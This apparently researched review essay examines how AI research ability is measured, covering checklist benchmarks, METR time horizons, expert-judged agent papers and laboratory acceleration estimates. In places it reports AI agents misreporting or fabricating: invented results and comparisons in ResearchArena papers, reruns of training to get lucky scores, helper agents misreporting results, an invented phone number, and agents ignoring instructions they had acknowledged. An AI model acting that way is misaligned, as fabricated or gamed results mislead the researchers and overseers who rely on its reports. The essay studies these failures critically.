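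The 75 checklists contain 1,173 items. Lin and colleagues don't treat the original agent's work as the right answer, because the researcher's later messages often show that it fell short. If the researcher complained afterwards about something they had wanted but not stated, it can become an item if a competent researcher could have inferred it at the cut. Personal preferences and new requests the researcher made later are left out. An item can't prescribe a method, so any valid solution passes.

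A language model, GLM-5.3, judges each item. If $r_{c,k}$ is 1 when the agent satisfies item *k* of task *c* and 0 when it doesn't, the main score is

$$\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c}\prod_{k} r_{c,k}$$

The product is 1 only if every item passes, so one miss fails the task. A second score gives partial credit by averaging the share of items passed. Each model attempted every task three times.

| Model | Tasks with every item passed | Average share of items passed |
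|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 66.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 86.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8% | 79.7% |

The two columns differ so much because many failures are near misses. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items. A researcher could probably get many of these fixed with one more message, so the strict score understates how useful the agents would be in conversation. (GPT-6.1-Sol also ran in different agent software from the others, which may account for part of its lead.)

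Qwen3.8-Max scores 93.0% on the version of PaperBench in which nobody runs the code. PaperBench gives partial credit, so that score is more comparable to 85.5% than to 37.8%, which makes the gap 7.5 points rather than 55.2.

### Two repairs that both worked

In one task, a researcher was reproducing CylindFormer, a published method that locates a camera by matching its photographs to a three-dimensional scan. The method's official repository contained only a README file, so the researcher had an agent write the code from the paper. Training had started, but one part of the loss stayed at zero and each step took about 28 seconds. The researcher's fourth message asked for a fix, and the task begins there, with 18 unfinished project files, the paper and the training log. The agent being tested gets one GPU and four hours.

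The instructions are to get training running again and keep the method consistent with the paper. Two of the 20 checklist items come directly from these instructions. Three more are ordinary expectations, such as being able to load the saved model and continue training it. The other 15 come from the paper or the earlier conversation.

Lin and colleagues compare two attempts in which training resumed, the loss was above zero, and the parameters changed. One attempt passed all 20 items and the other passed 16.

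The weaker repair changed the method in ways that are easy to miss. The paper's loss depends on the distance *d* between a model's numerical descriptions of an image patch and a patch of the scan. Roughly, it pulls matching patches together until *d* is below 0.1 and pushes other pairs apart until *d* is above 1.4. The weaker repair used *d*² but kept both thresholds. Since *d*² reaches 0.1 when *d* is 0.32, and 1.4 when *d* is 1.18, training stops pulling and pushing much sooner than in the paper. The agent used the same formula in a second loss, so it lost two items because of this change. It also combined two tests for patch overlap into one and misaligned some coordinates, which moved samples to the edge of the grid.

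Nobody measured how accurately either trained model located the camera, so the changes may have done little harm to accuracy. They would still spoil the reproduction, because if the results came out worse than the published ones, the researcher couldn't tell whether the paper or the repair was at fault. Both repairs would have passed a script that checked whether training was running, as well as the five items that don't depend on the paper or the earlier conversation.

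### The same work under two standards

Lin and colleagues extended this comparison to all 75 tasks. They sorted the checklist items by origin and recalculated the strict score for three models. The narrowest version of the checklist includes only the deliverables stated in the request and general professional norms. The next adds requirements from earlier decisions and from material in the workspace. The full checklist also includes a few items that were discovered only through later rework.

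| Model | Delivery and general norms | Plus earlier decisions and workspace | Full checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

This is close to a controlled test of clean scoring, because only the set of items that count changes. The agents' work and the verdict on each item stay the same, so the whole drop comes from the scoring. Checking only the deliverables would have given these models about 1.7 to 2.5 times as many successes.

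The drop doesn't prove that requirements from context are especially hard to meet. Adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can only lower the score, whatever they are about. Suppose that three quarters of the items come from context, as in the CylindFormer task, and that agents fail every kind of item equally often and independently. A pass rate of 69% on the remaining quarter would then imply

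$$0.69^4 \approx 23\%$$

on the whole checklist, which is lower than any of the three models scored. Removing the same number of items at random would be a useful control.

DeepSeek and Kimi scored less than half a point apart on the narrow checklist but 11.6 points apart on the full one, which is better evidence that the added items measure something different. However, Lin and colleagues compared these three models because their narrow scores were similar, so other pairs might separate less.

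The experiment also has no human participants, so it shows an overestimate of absolute success but doesn't show whether success relative to people is overestimated. A person taking over a colleague's half-finished project might well miss one requirement in fifteen too. In METR's study of merged code, maintainers rejected about a third of the human work that their own projects had once accepted.

The percentages also depend on the judge. When two other language models judged the same items, they agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts, but the same judge was stricter in nine out of ten disagreements. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies such differences. The ranking of the models being tested barely changed, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages.

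Some stages of research went worse than others. Averaged over the seven models, agents met all the coding requirements in 71% of the tasks that had any, compared with 59% for designing experiments and 57% for running and diagnosing them. Coding requirements are also more numerous per task, which should have made that stage harder to pass in full. Tests that consist mostly of coding therefore probably overstate how well these models handle the rest of a project. (The models did best, at 86%, on setting up data and software, but each task has only about two items of that kind.)

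### Whose projects, and which moments

Researchers who agree to hand over their files may not be typical. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains programming software. In the longer sessions, people moved between fixing bugs, asking questions, planning and reviewing. Three public collections of similar sessions had visibly different mixes of requests, and Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone. Research at a leading AI company could differ at least as much from Lin and colleagues' projects. Only eight of their 75 tasks use a GPU, so large training runs are missing here too.

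Lin and colleagues also selected for difficulty. In a trial on ten sessions, GLM-5.3 passed 91.6% of the items when they cut the sessions near the middle, compared with 95.9% when they cut somewhat earlier and 97.7% somewhat later. With ten tasks at each position, this difference could be chance, but they cite it as a reason to cut near the middle. Everyday research requests are presumably easier, so GPT-6.1-Sol could probably complete more than 66.2% of them. However, the rule that someone must be able to check the outcome would raise the score if agents do worse on vague, exploratory requests.

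The Background summary probably raises scores because it lists what still applies, whereas an agent in a live session has to remember dozens of messages and notice when a later one overrides an earlier one. The size of the advantage is unclear. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 software tasks into three consecutive messages and found that this roughly doubled the cost for four models without consistently changing how many tasks they solved. But three messages with no reversals are much easier to follow than 36 messages with several reversals.

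Some software benchmarks involve more interaction than this, and others less. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a simulated user watches the coding agent and can redirect it or add a requirement. This restores some of the back-and-forth, but the score depends on how well the simulation imitates a person. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that merges requirements from several related sessions into one self-contained specification, so the requests are real but the agent no longer has to piece them together.

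### METR's five issues

METR's internal software issues are an earlier and much smaller set of this kind. Kwa and colleagues started with five issues, split one in two, and gave the six to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contractors attempted four. The table shows how long the contractors and the maintainers took, and o1's average grade on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | o1 |
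|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step that crashed | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 0.88 |
| Half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 0.85 |
| Comments to add in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0 |
| A missing correction in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0 |

The contractor's work on the last issue needed changes before anyone could merge it, and the contractor on the second issue worked on a slightly different version.

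At the time, o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If maintainers' times were the right measure of difficulty, it should have solved five-minute issues easily and 20-minute issues more often than not. Yet it failed every attempt at one of the three five-minute issues and at both 20-minute ones. By contractors' times, all four issues in the table take longer than o1's horizon, so mixed results are roughly what one would expect. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models' results are consistent with contractors' times and not with maintainers', though six issues are too few to support a more precise conclusion.

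The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, but the difference in minutes varied less. They needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes on every issue they tried, which seems to be the time it takes to find one's way around an unfamiliar project. Adding a fixed 80 minutes makes a five-minute job 17 times as long but an eight-hour job only a sixth longer.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar result when they checked SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Contractors took between 8 and 84 minutes on each of four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, and two to three hours on each of two fixes estimated at one to four hours. If this pattern holds, missing context inflates the measured length of short tasks more than that of long ones, which is the opposite of the stretching that Witkin suspects.

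Ten tasks are limited evidence for this pattern, and it may not hold for research. Nobody learns in 80 minutes what a group learned from a year of failed experiments. Kwa and colleagues note that new software engineers often need weeks before they contribute much.

### Which person to compare with

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR measures the wrong thing by timing outsiders, because people who know their project well do most software work. The essay objects that choosing tasks that need little context removes these people's advantage instead of measuring it. It proposes using tasks that need as much context as an ordinary job and timing people who already have that context.

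The objection is right if the question is whether an agent could take over a researcher's project. Contractors' times are more relevant to a company that wants to hand off a self-contained job it would otherwise give to an outsider. The two comparisons can produce very different results for the same model, so a time horizon means little unless the reader knows whose times it is based on.

Context also comes in several kinds, and an agent can have some but lack others. METR's contractors got stuck on unfamiliar tools such as DVC, a program that tracks versions of data, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger code base. In Lin and colleagues' newer tasks, agents receive all the files and a written summary of earlier decisions, but most agents still overlook requirements. Better documentation would therefore close only part of the gap between an agent and an insider.

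Graders need context too. When METR's maintainers graded the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88–91%. The figure for contractors was 50–60%, and they took more than twice as long. An evaluator who hires outsiders to judge research in progress may save money but get unreliable grades.

### Requests from users and tasks from memory

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from the requests of people already using an AI agent for scientists, which their company, K-Dense, runs. They took the first message from each of 178 sessions, word for word and with its attachments, and ran it on nine models. Three language models judged the results because there are no reference answers.

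First messages don't build on earlier decisions, but nobody has tidied them, and the real files attached to some of them made the work harder. A majority of the judges considered the user's request fully satisfied in 50.7% of runs without attachments and 35.6% of runs with them. The strongest models did almost as well with attachments as without, while the weak ones did much worse, so a test without attachments would understate the differences between models. The absolute figures are uncertain, because the strictest judge was satisfied with 22% of all runs and the most lenient with 49%. Two thirds of the requests are about biology or medicine, so the results are weak evidence about machine learning research in particular.

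Wang and colleagues built AI research tasks from researchers' memories instead of their records, asking students and interns to write tasks based on difficulties they had met when working with agents. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript whose experimental results all end in the same digit, an obvious sign of fabrication. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and agent software detected this, while most of the others criticised smaller flaws.

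Writing tasks from memory avoids exposing anyone's files. But the author has to decide in advance what the agent should notice, and may leave out the irrelevant material that would normally hide it.

### Privacy and shelf life

Research in progress contains unpublished ideas, other people's data and sometimes passwords. Brueckner and colleagues relied on their platform's terms of service and didn't separately notify the users whose requests they selected. They sent the unredacted requests and attachments to outside model providers, which had agreed not to keep the data. They will publish scores but never the requests, so nobody outside the company can test a new model on them.

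Lin and colleagues plan to release their tasks with minimal workspace content. They replace names, file paths and dataset identifiers with aliases, and remove or replace unpublished data. A second person checks that the instructions still make sense. Releasing the tasks this way makes the results easier to verify, but they acknowledge that anonymising a project can remove clues an agent needs. The unpublished data may also be what made the project new.

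These tasks can become contaminated once they are released. Lin and colleagues have already published the full CylindFormer checklist, including the thresholds that the weaker repair misapplied, so later models may learn the answers in training. The agent in that task also has internet access, so if CylindFormer's inventors ever add code to their empty repository, the agent could download a correct version of most of the method. It would still have to fit that code into a particular half-finished project, which protects such tasks slightly more than problems whose solution is a single number or program.

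Researchers produce new sessions every day, so an evaluator who keeps finding researchers willing to share them can replace tasks as they leak. AI laboratories have the largest supply of sessions in their usage data, but they also train the models being tested.

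## Whole research projects judged by experts

Lin and colleagues could write a checklist for each ARE-bench task because each task is a single step with a checkable outcome. A whole project is much harder to specify in advance. The agent has to choose hypotheses, decide which experiments would settle them and notice when an approach has failed, and two good projects on the same question can produce very different papers. A few groups have therefore let agents carry out entire projects and asked experts to judge the results.

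### A shadow evaluation

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the question of a paper that isn't public yet:

1. The paper's authors write down its central question without hinting at promising approaches, and help to set a budget that should be enough to answer it.
2. The agent does the research and writes its own paper. It can use the open web, because the answer isn't there.
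3. The authors grade the agent's paper as they would grade a conference submission.

This keeps the task free of contamination without an invented domain or a ban on reading. It also removes the scoring program.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. The first is about whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The goal of the second is a detector for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data and silently gets less accurate when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The detector should raise an alarm when accuracy falls, ignore harmless changes such as a rescaled column, and exploit something specific to this type of model.

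The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools and manages its work. It had six days, $3,000 of credits for calls to the model, and further credits for GPUs. It could also ask for reviews from three outside AI tools and from a helper agent that saw only the finished manuscript. One author of each original paper wrote the expert review.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
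|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### How the projects went wrong

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered this question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. That didn't happen. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature review, and both recognised the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas. (Less of the reading reached the final papers, which had 16 and 36 references, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals.)

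The agents then dropped those hypotheses too quickly. On the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when its first attempt gave some positive results. On the detector project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left but never resumed the search.

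A failed test is a poor reason to drop an idea if the test was weak. To use invented numbers, if two of six ideas would work and a small test detects a working idea only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test has a 49% chance (0.7²) of missing both good ones. The agents also tested their most ambitious ideas first, so they tended to end up with their least interesting ones.

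The detector paper concluded that no signal from inside the model could beat methods that ignore its internals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the individual negative results were probably right. He objected to concluding from a few failures that success was impossible in general, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper's alternative detector was also close to published methods. It scored 0.76 on synthetic changes in the data and 0.60 on real-world changes, where 0.5 is chance.

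The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, though its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the human experts' verdicts. It raised several of the objections that the experts later considered decisive, such as the hand-picked personality traits, but mixed them with many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

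Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, a laboratory could use AI reviewers to train AI systems to do better research. But they point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

Some failures were more mundane. One agent spent only about a third of its credits for model calls and the other about 40%, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. The rules also required the agents to produce a paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the detector agent to present a negative result as a finding.

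They found no significant cheating, whereas agents in InnovationEval reran training until they got better scores by chance. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Perhaps the agents had less to gain from cheating because they had no score to raise by rerunning.

### The dispute over the scaffold

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and checks. A bad one can make a capable model perform poorly. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, reports this criticism from Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier automated research system called the AI Scientist. Lu found the experiment interesting but thought the agent had too few guardrails, and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of its problems. Kapoor answered that the team had tried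 to be fair, had extended the deadline, and was still improving the scaffold and testing better models.

A bug in the scaffold, OpenClaw, forced Kirgis and colleagues to reset the session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. They doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in the number of resets.

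They also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found and used a dataset with real-life changes, which was a clear improvement. But both models managed their budgets badly. Opus had left most of its money unspent, while Sol spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a proper test of its best one. Like Opus, Sol ended with underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

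In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the same group had already used a similar setup to have an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials, and it invented a phone number for the review process. Of the $1,000 cost, $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. OpenClaw can evidently support an agent through a long job, although a working app is much easier to recognise than a good research result.

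Lu is probably right about the page limit and the unspent credits, since ordinary software can count pages and stop an agent from finishing early. A general guardrail seems less likely to fix the choice of data. A rule such as "use real datasets" would have helped the detector project, but someone who adds it after seeing the failure is doing part of the research. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately avoided instructions specific to either question. They wrote general rules against rushing the exploration, which the agents acknowledged and then ignored.

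### Two papers and their judges

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often an agent would succeed. If each of its papers has probability *p* of acceptance, both fail with probability

$$(1-p)^2$$

The 12 collaborators' median forecast was that a paper had a 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept. At that rate, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time, so the two rejections are no reason to think the forecast was wrong. Even if the chance were 50%, both would be rejected a quarter of the time. The reviews are more informative than the number of rejections because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that both had the same kinds of fault.

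The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper." He added that he wouldn't put this in a review, but the comment shows how easily a judge can measure an agent's paper against their own. Several of the judges were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the reviews and the working records for the paper that is now public.

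Blind peer review avoids these biases but has other problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many cheap AI-generated papers and announce only those accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of ten would be accepted 65% of the time. Nguyen's objections, by contrast, depended on close knowledge of which signals fail and which methods already exist.

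The evaluation also lacks a human control, since nobody gave a competent researcher the same question, six days and the same budget. A rushed human paper might not have reached the NeurIPS standard either. The original authors took months and used far more GPU time, although the agent had to answer only one question from each paper and didn't use up its resources. A blind comparison of human and AI papers written under the same limits would be fairer, but a thorough review takes days of an expert's time.

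It's also unclear which ability was missing. Kirgis and colleagues blame a lack of creativity and judgement, but some of their co-authors think the agents reasoned badly or became fixated on an early idea. An agent that drops a hypothesis after one weak test may not know how strong a test needs to be, or may misjudge how much time it has. Experimenters could separate these explanations by intervening partway through. The problem would have been the agent's experimental design if a well-designed experiment from an expert rescued the project, or its reluctance to backtrack if telling it to start again was enough.

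Kapoor says the team didn't assess "research taste", the ability to decide at the outset what is worth studying. In that respect, the task was still easier than a project the agent had to choose itself.

### Reviews with and without the code

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agents choose the research question as well. Their setup, ResearchArena, gave three agents only a computer science topic, such as computer vision or operating system design, and short general guidelines. Each agent attempted each of 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 each.

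The papers went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic tool, read only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper alongside its files, looking mainly for dishonest or careless reporting. The first two columns of the table use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Manuscript only | With code and results | Paper doesn't match its files | Faulty or invented references | Underpowered experiments |
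|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

From the first column alone, Claude Code seems to write papers about as well as people do. The same tool gave an average of 5.59 to 100 accepted papers from the 2025 ICLR conference and 5.34 to 100 rejected ones, and Claude Code's average lies between the two. But the tool can barely tell accepted papers from rejected ones. The standard deviations of the two groups are 0.59 and 0.75. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that a random accepted paper scores higher than a random rejected one is

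$$\Phi\left(\frac{5.59-5.34}{\sqrt{0.59^2+0.75^2}}\right) \approx 0.60$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would give 0.50. The human reviewers' scores differed much more, by 1.52 points, though the conference based its decisions on those scores, so they have an unfair advantage in this comparison.

The agents looked worse when Zhang and colleagues judged whether the tool's written comments on each paper amounted to an acceptance. The comments did for 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, but for only 41% of Claude Code's papers and 5% of Kimi Code's. Papers with nearly the same score can therefore get quite different recommendations.

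Scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points when reviewers could open the files. The change of reviewers may also have contributed, because the second set were different AI systems with different instructions. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the review for the human papers, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. A cleaner test would give the same reviewers the same papers with and without the files.

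The manual inspection is stronger evidence because people can check the numbers in a paper against the recorded results. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Codex was much more honest, but often wrote pilot studies too small to support an interesting conclusion. A check for honesty alone would have rated Codex well above Claude Code, whose experiments were more substantial. Both automated reviews also counted candour about negative results as a strength, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers wouldn't do.

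Codex didn't score higher when it used faster chips to repeat the eight topics that needed a GPU. Its average score from the reviewers with file access went from 4.51 to 4.26. This fits the shadow evaluation, in which Opus left much of its budget unused.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a leading conference. This is their own verdict, and it concerns models from early 2026, but it agrees with *Into the Unknown*, where none of 135 submissions met conditions that scientists had set in advance. Three quite different ways of judging have therefore led to the same result.

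Results from a larger collection are slightly more favorable. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in AI, and reports 282 expert reviews of 140 of them. It calls the output reviewable and occasionally strong. With that many papers, one can estimate how often a system does good work, which is impossible with two. But with only about two reviews per paper, reviewers could easily miss the sort of problem that Nguyen found.

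*FARS* also uses the Stanford tool to compare its system with earlier ones. Three papers by the second version of the AI Scientist averaged only 2.40. These are probably the three that went to a conference workshop for blind review, where one scored high enough for acceptance. The tool and the human reviewers evidently rated that paper differently, and there is no independent standard to show which rating was right.

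### METR's judgement tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026, in which models failed to design a useful evaluation, also measured how fast they are improving on checkable tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven and a half months. The older calculation, from o1's horizon and a 218-day doubling time, put month-long tasks in late 2029, more than two years later than the new rate implies.

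METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's original method and allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the completion times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

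ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend. If it did, the hardest tasks would look too short, and horizons would presumably have grown faster than they appear to have. Witkin's suspicion about the contractors implies the opposite error.

METR's own researchers scored the proposals in Kinniment and colleagues' evaluation-design task. Unlike the shadow papers, these proposals went to people who could have used them, so the judges' preferences are a legitimate part of the standard. It would still help to know how many proposals from human researchers METR finds useful, since most human ideas for evaluations probably don't get used either.

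The grades have improved, though, according to Newsroom America. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A proposal can apparently pass this bar and still not be useful, so a forecast would depend heavily on which standard it used. Forecasters also can't estimate even a rough doubling time from a few verbal grades, because nobody knows whether the step from "borderline" to "useful" is larger or smaller than the step from "clearly below" to "borderline".

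METR seems to have used a version of its other judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments, in September too. METR (2026) lists it among five tasks for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, along with a restricted version of the contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The test uses a dataset of arguments with existing ratings. A program can presumably compare a model's ratings with those, so the test is easy to repeat, but laboratories could also train on it.

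Evaluation design is harder to turn into training data because an expert has to assess every new proposal, which also makes progress slower to measure. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The week-long horizon therefore can't be used as an estimate of the horizon on judgement tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

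## Records and trials from working AI laboratories

AI laboratories use their own models for research every day, so their records cover work that nobody has simplified for a test. But the laboratories choose which records to publish, and each has an interest in how its records look.

### When the tests saturate

Before Anthropic releases a model, it has to judge whether the model could automate research. Artificial tasks can support a negative answer even if they are much easier than real research, because a model that fails them presumably can't do real research either. This argument stops working once a test is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them. A model that passes may be able to do real research, or only the part of it that a program can grade.

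In late 2025, Anthropic already described all its AI research evaluations as close to saturation, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. Its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

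METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box.
- Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Employees who had given the reassuring answer got no similar prompt to reconsider.
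- One of the five never directly answered the question. As METR (2026) put it in May, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.
- The survey's opening described it as a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it read only summaries of those conversations. METR also pointed out a gap in the argument. If agents did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, AI progress could speed up enormously without the model replacing anyone.

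METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Public use is better evidence than a survey of 16 people, but it arrives only after the release that the evaluation was supposed to inform. (Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.)

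### Anthropic's own figures

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported results from a fixed test in which each new model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure measures how much faster the finished code runs, not how much faster research goes.

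Claude also did well on less tidy work. In May it succeeded in 76% of sessions with the most open-ended coding requests, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and had models suggest the next step. A judging model that could see how the session ended rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%, give or take about eight points. The 64% figure can't show that the model has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a bad choice.

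Tom's Hardware notes that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Investors presumably like to hear that a company's product speeds up its own work. But Anthropic also volunteered several facts that weaken its case, including that people are still much better than Claude at choosing goals.

### METR's assessment of the pace

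*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has two parts. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

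In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based evaluations were saturating. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the non-public version of Anthropic's risk report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the twofold threshold.

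METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

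METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The extra progress is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

The 1.9 is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Because the assessment measures the pace of research by benchmark scores, it is much less useful for checking whether benchmarks exaggerate research ability. The index would also rise faster if Anthropic had only become better at training models on gradable tasks. The interviews and internal data might rule this out, but most of the best evidence isn't public.

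In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown what was still holding research back. He adds that progress across the released models alone fits a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

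METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, and METR depends on companies for this kind of access. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR let Anthropic edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic's interests conflict because fast progress attracts investors and because the company has said that lower confidence about automation would require it to write more comprehensive risk reports.

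### Google's different answer

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but finds that some components are becoming automated, with people still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

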